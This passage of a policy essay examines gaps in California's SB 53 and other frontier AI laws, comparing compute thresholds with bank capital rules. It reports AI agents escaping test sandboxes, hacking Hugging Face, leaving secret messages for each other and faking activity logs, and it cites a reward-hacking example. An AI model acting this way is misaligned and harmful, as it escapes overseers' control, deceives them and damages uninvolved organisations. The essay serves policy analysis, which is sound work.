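The model must first have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI's models had arguably done this by bypassing restrictions and trying to pass a test with stolen answers. But the models might simply have used every available means to solve the task. In July, the public didn't know whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

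More evidence of deception came out in late August, when the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation of the models' behaviour. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, METR found that the AI agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log is hard to explain except as an attempt to mislead whoever reads it.

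The deception must also have occurred outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, not to make models deceive the company or attack a real business. The wording supports their reading, because "this behavior" refers to the deception. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also explains that agents had already found unauthorised ways to communicate and reach the internet in May and June, during training runs, which were not evaluations.

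The last condition, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to meet, is that the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that can hack on its own could do more damage than one that can't, but most improvements in capability increase the damage a model could do. A break-in with little financial loss also falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

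OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. But SB 53 sets no baseline for measuring an increase in risk, so a developer that already expected such behaviour could argue that the incident had demonstrated nothing new.

These conditions also mean that a developer has to investigate an incident before it knows whether it must report it. Someone usually has to examine a model's logs in detail to know whether the model deceived its developer. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is meant to give the state this kind of information, so a developer shouldn't need to have it before the duty to report begins.

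### The emergency office's finding

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, the deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, was asked whether the office had received any reports under SB 53. He said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic but that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). He added that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed their recent incidents voluntarily.

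Snow didn't specify which threshold he meant. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, responded by listing the thresholds for computing, injuries and property damage, among others, but not the deception category. Snow also spoke more than two weeks before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their detailed findings. His testimony shows how the responsible office understood the law at the time, but it isn't a reasoned decision on whether the models' deception was reportable.

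The incident might also have fallen outside the law because of the models' size. All four categories concern frontier models, and GPT-4.5 was the only OpenAI model above the 10^26 FLOP threshold on Epoch AI's May 2026 list. If neither of the main models in the July incident exceeded that threshold, OpenAI would have had no duty to report the incident, whatever the models did.

Cal OES later told Mission Local that the act isn't meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That describes the law fairly, but the Hugging Face incident was highly unusual. Snow had told legislators that it and the similar incidents were the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously breaking into uninvolved companies' live systems.

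SB 53's findings suggest that legislators wanted such events reported. The findings list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control as concerns, and describe incident reports as a way to help the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. The narrow wording was a compromise. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm" to address opponents' concerns.

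This was a drafting gap under the definitions used for arbitrage. Nothing suggests that OpenAI arranged its testing to avoid a report. Some industry groups lobbied for a narrower bill, but that is different from rearranging an activity to avoid a rule already in force. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so the gap will exist there too. Their shorter deadline of 72 hours won't apply to an event outside the definition.

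### When the deadline starts

Under SB 53, a developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger. The act doesn't explain what counts as discovery, which matters in OpenAI's case because the company learned about the incident in stages. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how significant that activity was. An alert on July 19 led to a wider investigation, and OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

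If the first signs had counted as the discovery of a critical safety incident, OpenAI's report would have been due around mid-June, about a month before its models broke into Hugging Face. If discovery is dated to July 20, the report would have been due on August 4. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded sooner to some early signs, and there is no evidence that it delayed on purpose. But a company that wanted more time could benefit from a slow internal process, because it could argue that it had discovered nothing until a senior person understood what the engineers had seen.

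A report might also contain very little. The act's reporting section, reproduced by Counsel Stack, lists four items for a report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. Reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must send legislators and the governor a yearly summary that does not name the companies. OpenAI's voluntary account was much more detailed than the act requires, and Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that such disclosures were probably more helpful than what the state would get under SB 53.

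### Voluntary disclosure by Anthropic and Meta

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Kyla Guru, a policy manager at Anthropic, told legislators that the models had not broken out of a closed environment. An outside partner had left the test connected to the internet by mistake, although Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access.

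According to Guru, one of the models involved was not a frontier model, so Anthropic would not have had to report that model's actions even if they had injured someone. Guru suggested that lawmakers consider whether the compute threshold was still right. This reporting gap matters more as developers build stronger models below 10^26 FLOP.

According to Snow, Meta also disclosed that its models had gained access to outside companies' systems. SB 53 did not require Anthropic or Meta to report these events, according to Mission Local.

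Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence of openness than OpenAI's. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it when OpenAI came forward, so OpenAI risked exposure if it stayed silent. Anthropic, by contrast, found its cases in old logs. But companies don't disclose everything. Mission Local notes that Reuters later linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which AI agents hijacked a German website.

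A company that discloses voluntarily can also limit what outsiders examine. METR and Redwood Research looked at activity from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had seen irregular behaviour in May. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate how well its safeguards and its response had worked, which are among the questions a regulator would most want answered.

### How a company could use the same wording

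A developer that wanted to avoid reporting incidents could use the deception category's exclusion for evaluations. Before each risky experiment, it could write a test plan that listed deception and attempts to evade monitoring among the behaviours it hoped to elicit. If a model then deceived its overseers during the test, the developer could argue that the exclusion applied. This would be arbitrage if the developer had widened the plan to avoid reporting, since the wider plan would not make the experiment any safer.

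The company could also investigate less. If nobody checks whether a model altered its logs, the company may never learn the facts that would require it to report. Arnold and Llerena warn of a similar incentive for risk assessments. If a company must report only when it makes an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for one, the company gains by assessing less thoroughly or not at all.

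A company could also run its riskiest experiments on models below 10^26 FLOP. None of these methods requires much legal skill, so AI models that are good at finding loopholes would add little. The rules already give a company several grounds for deciding that an incident isn't reportable, and the company decides first.

### Enforcement under other laws

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, pursued the Hugging Face incident under broader powers. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report, Bonta signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta also said he was watching whether the AI industry complied with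 state laws, including those on consumer protection, data security and privacy.

California's attorney general then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, and sued the company on November 16. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products were. These allegations don't depend on whether the incident was reportable. Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), although Alabama is not one of the three states with a frontier AI law.

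General laws may punish conduct that the reporting rules miss, but an attorney general can investigate only known incidents. If a model escapes a test and only the developer's staff notice, the attorney general's broad powers are of little use unless the company or a whistleblower reports it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had produced a different kind of dispute in its second month, February 2026, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how OpenAI classifies and manages severe risks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards the framework required.

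*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the disagreement over safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require them only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had published this interpretation in the safety report released with the model.

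On OpenAI's reading, the result depended on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model didn't, but accepted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier and weaker model had already led global benchmarks for autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, had read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

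The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If OpenAI's reading is correct, it complied with a commitment that was narrower than some readers had thought. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI broke the law, but did not evade it in the sense used for bank and AI rules, because it published its interpretation instead of hiding what it had done. Neither version is clearly arbitrage, since there is no evidence that OpenAI chose the original wording to leave itself a loophole.

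### Company documents as law

Safety frameworks were voluntary promises before SB 53, but a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework can now face a civil penalty. But the law sets no particular standards for a framework's content, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. The developer decides which capabilities are dangerous, how to test for them and what precautions to take.

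Letting developers write their own frameworks has advantages, because they know their models better than legislators do and can update a framework much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But disputes over wording are likely when the company that must obey the text also wrote it. A court can interpret an unclear statute by looking for the legislature's purpose, but the best evidence of an unclear framework's purpose may be the company's own account, which it can give after deciding to release a model. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks.

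The penalty also discourages companies from making precise promises. Suppose one company promises to delay any model that scores above 60 percent on a named hacking test, and another promises "appropriate safeguards" for models with "significant" hacking ability. An outsider could catch the first company breaking its promise by checking a single score. The second company could almost always plausibly argue that it had complied, even if its precautions were weaker. A company that wanted to avoid the duty could choose vague wording from the start, or make a safeguard depend on a property that nobody can yet measure well.

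A developer could also change its framework openly. SB 53 allows material modifications if the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute's safety index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. The public is more likely to notice a published change than a new interpretation of the old wording.

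The act's ban on misleading statements about a framework doesn't apply to good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The separate duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. If a court preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could therefore be liable for not complying, even if it had a defence for saying that it had complied.

German bank supervisors had to approve each internal model before a bank could use it to calculate its capital requirements, and banks still produced risk estimates that were too low. California doesn't approve AI companies' frameworks. Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028, but auditors will still have to decide what an ambiguous sentence in a company's framework commits it to do.

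## Do AI developers have reason to avoid the rules, as banks did?

Avoiding a rule makes sense only if the company saves more than it gives up. Banks saved a great deal by using conduits. By the earlier rough estimate, holding full capital against $10 billion of corporate loans would have cost a bank about $40 million a year, four times what a conduit earned on those loans, and the cost would have grown with every further loan.

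### What the AI laws cost today

SB 53's duties are mainly writing, assessing and reporting. If a developer with $20 billion of revenue employed 50 people full time on them at $500,000 each, it would spend $25 million a year, or about 0.1 percent of its revenue. These figures are assumptions, but even if the cost were ten times higher, it would be only about 1 percent of revenue. The cost also grows slowly, because each new model needs another transparency report but the developer already has the framework and the staff.

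Maximum penalties are much higher in Europe than in California. This laboratory would take in $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, in less than half an hour. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of yearly turnover would be $600 million, or 24 times the assumed cost of compliance. Penalties apply to companies that break a rule, so they affect arbitrage only indirectly. A company willing to break the law has little reason to design a lawful way around a duty if ignoring it costs $1 million. A larger fine deters companies from breaking the rule, but it also gives them more reason to find a lawful way around it.

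Staying below the compute threshold can be expensive. If the laboratory limited its next training run and the weaker model cost it 1 percent of its sales, it would lose $200 million a year to save at most $25 million. If it had already trained a frontier model, it would avoid only publishing a transparency report and reporting incidents involving the new model.

Companies may still have reason to avoid the duty to report incidents. A report takes little staff time, but it can prompt officials to investigate. California has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and a company that fears a similar lawsuit might care much more about what a report reveals than about the work of writing it.

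Putting safeguards in place costs far more than filing reports. OpenAI said that stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). SB 53 requires such measures only if the developer has promised them in its own framework. A law that required them of every developer it covered would give developers a stronger reason to avoid being covered.

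### Developers want to use less compute anyway

Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the Carnegie proposal to regulate companies instead of models, compared compute thresholds with American banking law, which imposes more rules on larger banks, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024). He argued that the banking rules create some bad incentives, but that companies generally still want to grow. AI developers, however, want to spend less on compute whatever the law says, because it is an expense. Ball thought a compute threshold would give them another reason to economise.

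Ball saw the same pressure throughout the industry. Start-ups, universities and most Chinese developers had few chips and needed to use them efficiently. Google and OpenAI had many more, but a tiny gain in efficiency could save them millions of dollars. He cited an open model from Cohere that had roughly one-eighteenth as many parameters as the original GPT-4, then a year old, and outperformed it.

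A simple example shows how much a threshold adds to this pressure. A developer is choosing between a training run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP and one of 1.2 × 10^26. It gains from the larger run if:

extra revenue − extra compute cost > extra compliance cost

Suppose the larger run costs $30 million more and brings in $40 million more. Without a law, the developer makes an extra $10 million by choosing it. If this is the developer's first frontier model and it has enough revenue to face all of SB 53's duties, compliance costs another $25 million, so it chooses the smaller run. A developer that already complies might pay only $1 million more and would still choose the larger run. The law changes the decision mainly for newcomers, and only when the larger run adds little profit. If better methods let the smaller run produce an equally good model, developers would choose it even without the law.

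Ball also thought lawmakers faced a dilemma. If they raised the threshold as the frontier advanced, the law would cover only the largest companies, even though smaller ones would soon reach the same capabilities with less compute. If they left it at 10^26, cheaper chips would eventually bring much of the industry under the law. State legislators left it there. Ball was right about the incentive, but so far the threshold has covered too few models rather than too many. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models, for example, don't exceed it.

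### The case for an inexact filter

Defenders of thresholds reply that a first filter doesn't have to be exact. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, also from 2024, agrees with Heim and Koessler that compute should determine only which models developers must test. It adds that without a filter, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model, which would hurt start-ups most.

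The article also considers whether a company might train a large model in secret. The company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and lie to the government, and would have a good chance of being caught. This is a strong argument against evasion, but a company that lawfully stays below a threshold doesn't have to lie.

The filter argument justifies unnecessary tests better than it justifies missed models. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, its developer wastes some money on tests, but if a dangerous model falls below it, the developer doesn't have to test it, so testing can't correct the mistake. Transformer relied on the observation that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. Anthropic's disclosure shows that this pattern is no longer reliable.

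The article anticipated part of the problem. OpenAI's first reasoning model had just shown that training compute might matter less in future. The article suggested also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or covering any model as capable as those above the threshold. It called the last option "a bit of a fudge" but preferred it to having no filter. The argument for having some threshold still holds, but it gives little support for keeping the threshold at 10^26.

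### Companies that asked for stricter rules

Developers who wanted to escape frontier AI laws would probably oppose stricter ones, as OpenAI used to. It fought SB 1047 and didn't support SB 53 until after Governor Newsom had signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned the governor that a "patchwork of state rules" could slow innovation without making AI safer.

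On August 21, 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 with rules that would have applied to the tests that had gone wrong. Developers would have to monitor frontier models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. They would also have to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

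OpenAI gave up little by making the request. California's legislative session was nearly over, and OpenAI was already changing its own safety rules because of the attack. The following month, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer endorsed four more California bills that the legislature had already passed. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them and said it reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

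Anthropic has asked for a rule that would cover more of its own models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish said that lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He said the company considered this reasonable. In its June framework, Anthropic (2026) also recommended outside evaluations, penalties that rise with a company's global revenue, and some way to block or deter the release of dangerous models, which a company planning to stay outside the rules would be unlikely to propose.

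But the framework copied SB 53's narrow conditions for incidents involving deception or loss of control, so a developer could still have argued that it didn't have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Anthropic published the framework a month before that attack and may not have foreseen the problem.

Anthropic's later lobbying is harder to reconcile with the June framework. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. The draft let evaluators certify themselves, although the framework had warned that companies might shop for lenient ones. Hashim (2026) concluded in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the company's business interests had prevailed over its safety concerns. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise part of the draft.

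### The moat criticism

Sceptics think large developers support strict rules because the rules hurt smaller competitors more. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared specialises in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the costs of OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" around established companies. For example, the assumed $25 million compliance cost is about 0.1 percent of revenue for a laboratory earning $20 billion, but 5 percent for one that has just passed $500 million.

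SB 53 exempts companies below that revenue from most of its duties, which weakens the criticism for very small developers. Anthropic's framework similarly exempts companies that have no more than $500 million of AI revenue and spend no more than $1 billion a year on AI research. But start-ups dispute that such exemptions free them from higher compliance burdens, according to Lawfare. The investor David Sacks warned that Anthropic's draft bill would eventually cover much smaller companies too, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). OpenAI made the argument itself in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules, and told Newsom that large firms could absorb costs that "early-stage teams often cannot".

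Anthropic has faced the same suspicion. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when it called for slower progress.

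The companies give different reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that commercial competition can push every developer towards less caution. He says he changed his mind about slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and because of the Hugging Face attack. Lehane wants federal duties to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and says these duties shouldn't entrench the leading companies. Kimura thought both explanations could be true, since a rule can be necessary and still help the companies that ask for it.

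Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of its motives than lobbying, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both taken such actions without any law requiring them to. Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold.

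Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). One would expect this gap from a company that will accept a strict rule if its competitors must obey it too, but won't accept the full delay alone. Such a company may be sincere and still be tempted to avoid the rule later, because avoiding a rule is most profitable when everyone else complies. Banks likewise had reasons both to support capital rules and to avoid them.

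### What would make avoidance worthwhile

Developers have shown this support while the rules cost them little. Requiring a licence for each new model could cost them much more by delaying sales. Suppose a new model would add $4 billion a year to a developer's sales, and regulators take 90 days to approve it. The wait would postpone about $1 billion of sales, roughly 40 times the assumed yearly cost of complying with SB 53, and competitors might take some of those customers permanently. The developer would then have good reason to describe a new model as an update to an approved one, or to keep it just below the size that requires a licence.

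Developers would have a different reason to avoid a rule that made them wait before using a new model to help build its successor. A laboratory that avoided a 90-day wait could gain up to three months on its competitors with each generation of models. To avoid the wait, it might argue that the new model was only checking code or tidying data, and that neither task counted as improving the next model.

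Limits on training would be even more tempting to avoid, and researchers have already found ways around one proposal. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

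A lower loss means a better model, so a developer would need to keep its model's loss above the limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. A developer could easily do something subtler. If the limit is 1.90 and its model would score 1.85, it could make the model give the correct token a probability about 22,000 times too low for one token in a hundred. The loss on each of those tokens would rise by 10, which would raise the average by 0.1, to 1.95. The model would then comply and keep almost all of its ability.

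Larsen and colleagues think auditors would probably notice crude tricks, but that some changes to training would be hard to classify. They still favour the proposal because it would slow development and developers could improve the standard over time. They warn that a company could keep discovering better methods without using them, then advance very quickly if it dropped the limit. A cap on the computing used for research would have a similar weakness, since the company could move its chips back to research at any time.

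Kaplan objected that a limit based on loss ignores reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, so the limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 scored higher on Anthropic's capability index. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he also thought companies could easily avoid the limit, and that it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Basel I likewise pushed banks towards riskier loans.

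Liability works differently because it usually depends on the harm done. A developer that must pay for damage caused by its carelessness gains nothing by training with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.1 × 10^26. Amodei (2026) outlines his principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and says that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If lawmakers offered that protection, some developers might want the law to cover them. Stricter liability only for models above a threshold would give developers a new reason to stay below it.

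Liability also deters a company only up to the value of what it owns. A small laboratory that caused $1 billion of damage could go bankrupt after paying a fraction of it.

### Companies with less reputation to lose

Public attention makes avoidance riskier for the best-known developers. Their employees are part of the reason. In July, 1,134 people working in AI signed a request asking Washington for a way to slow the race. Amodei says many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in the practice once they heard this. Investors didn't seem to object to restraint either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait, although one morning's price is weak evidence.

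Some companies may care less. A Google DeepMind employee, quoted in The Next Web, asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" The remark isn't evidence of arbitrage, because a company can be unwilling to slow down and still have no interest in staying below the threshold. xAI trained two of the three models that Epoch AI placed above 10^26 FLOP.

The incentive to avoid the rules is probably strongest for a lesser-known developer with a few private clients and revenue near $500 million. Compliance would take a larger share of its income than of the leading developers' income, and few outsiders would notice how it had structured its business. It would also gain more than the leaders from AI models that search for loopholes. A laboratory with almost no revenue has fewer obligations to avoid.

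The table compares the two industries as they stand in December 2026.

| | Banks | AI developers | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxies | Risk weights and asset size stand in for danger | Training compute and revenue stand in for danger | Yes |
| Private information | Banks know more about their loans than supervisors do | Developers keep compute totals and training plans secret | Yes, and outsiders know even less about AI |
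| Speed of repair | Repairs that raised capital took at least seven years | The 2023 figure of 10^26 is still in the state laws | Yes, so far |
| Cost of being covered | A continuing charge on every loan | Mostly fixed reporting costs, small for a leading laboratory | No, unless lawmakers add licences or limits |
| Commercial pressure on the proxy | Banks usually want to grow | Developers want to use less compute | No, because compute falls without arbitrage |
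| Number of companies | Hundreds of conduits and many large banks | A handful of leading developers | No. Officials can watch each one, but can't use statistics to detect bunching |
| Public attention | Conduits were known mainly to specialists before 2007 | Incidents and lobbying make national news | No, except for little-known developers |
| Pace of technology | Conduits worked in much the same way for years | The compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year | No, and a slow repair does more harm |

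## Which repairs to AI rules are under way, and which would hold?

California has gone furthest towards repairing its rules. On September 18, 2026, two months after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Governor Newsom signed an executive order on AI safety. The order directed state agencies to speed up two new laws on AI auditing and to recommend further measures by November 16 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The agencies had to consider mandatory outside checks, auditors stationed inside AI companies, emergency shutdowns and wider incident reporting.

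California released its recommendations on November 18. Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and keep a verified plan for shutting down their models. The state could order a shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

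The governor's announcement doesn't mention the 10^26 threshold, but standards for all AI companies would make it matter much less. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold, would have to meet them too. If the standards literally covered all AI companies, they would also apply to a two-person company that sells a chatbot. Legislators will therefore still need some way to decide who must pay for independent testing, and they may well choose compute again.

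The recommendations have no legal force yet. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). A California bill ordinarily takes effect the January after it passes, so one passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Moses notes that legislators can act faster by adding an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, or by using a budget bill.

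SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions, but the review can only produce recommendations. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by letting a state agency set new compute thresholds by regulation from January 2027. The original definition would have stayed in force until the agency did so.

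### The federal argument over 10^25

Anthropic's June 2026 framework would apply federal law to companies that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The rules would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (2026).

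The framework also improves one detail of incident reporting. Its 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident or facts that would give it a reasonable belief that one has occurred. A company would therefore gain less by investigating slowly. But the framework keeps SB 53's narrow incident categories, and the deadline would never start for an event outside them.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration AI adviser, wrote in October that some ideas in Anthropic's leaked draft bill could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies", but he thought the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St. reported. On November 30 he said that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models. He argued that smaller developers would find the costs harder to absorb, according to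 EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Four days later, Kaplan's disclosure weakened the comparison with 10^27. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, so the gap for them is less than tenfold. Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. If a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP costs $30 million, one of 10^25 costs about $6 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. But the June framework would still exempt that start-up unless it also had large revenue or research spending. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs describing the draft bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language. If the bill keeps the company-size test, Sacks is wrong that it would cover such start-ups today, but may be right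 that it would "eventually". The framework adjusts the $500 million threshold for inflation but not for growth in the AI industry, so more companies will pass it each year.

A federal law could also undo state repairs. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic later called that wording "not precise enough". Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July, and safety advocates consider it stronger.

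### Europe's power to change the threshold

When the European Commission changes the AI Act's threshold through secondary legislation, the European Parliament and the member states have three months to object, and they can extend that period by another three. This process is much faster than the ordinary route in California.

Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but that by April 2026 it hadn't committed to doing so. The threshold reflected 2023 technology, and Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it within months. He described a conflict between keeping the rules up to date and keeping them predictable. The Commission was about to start enforcing the rules in August, and changing the threshold shortly before then would have unsettled companies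 that had prepared for it.

Europe has nearly the opposite problem from California, because its compute threshold of 10^25 may soon cover many models nowhere near the frontier. That is a reason to raise it, but raising it to 10^26 would remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of Anthropic's 2026 models. No single compute threshold would exclude the weaker models and still cover the strong, efficiently trained ones.

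### How long the repairs are taking

American export controls on AI chips show that officials can repair a rule fairly quickly. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Within about a month, Nvidia had the A800, a version of its A100 chip with links slow enough to fall outside the rule. The government dropped the link-speed test in October 2023 and relied on processing power instead. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay within the new limits, and in April 2025 the government required a licence for that chip too.

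Nvidia engaged in regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense, because it changed a product to fit a rule and customers in China could still use the product to train AI. The Commerce Department could respond within a year because it can rewrite export controls without a vote in Congress.

The table sets that case beside the AI laws. The dates for California assume an ordinary bill passed in 2027.

| Gap | Early warning | Action by December 2026 | Earliest repair | Delay |
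|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models below 10^26 in California | September 2024, Newsom's veto message | Review due by January 2027 | January 2028 | More than 3 years |
| Incidents without injury in California | July 2026, Hugging Face attack | Recommendations in November 2026 | January 2028 | About 18 months |
| No required outside audit in California | 2025, legislators dropped audits from SB 53 | Two laws on auditors, but no duty to hire one | January 2028 | More than 2 years |
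| Chip controls based on link speed | November 2022, the A800 | Repaired | October 2023 | About 1 year |

California's delays would be shorter than the seven years or more that banking regulators took to raise capital requirements, but AI also changes faster than banking. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when SB 53 came into force will take about 2.8 × 10^24 by January 2028. If a bill taking effect then only lowered the threshold to 10^25, the threshold would already be too high to cover that capability.

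### Why proxies in law stop working

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains such failures with an idea from AI research. Engineers call a system misspecified when the goal they gave it differs from the goal they had in mind. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would earn them by finishing the race. The agent earned more points by driving in circles to collect bonuses.

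A law is misspecified if enforcing its proxy doesn't achieve its purpose. An underinclusive rule misses conduct that legislators meant to cover, while an overinclusive one covers conduct they meant to leave alone.

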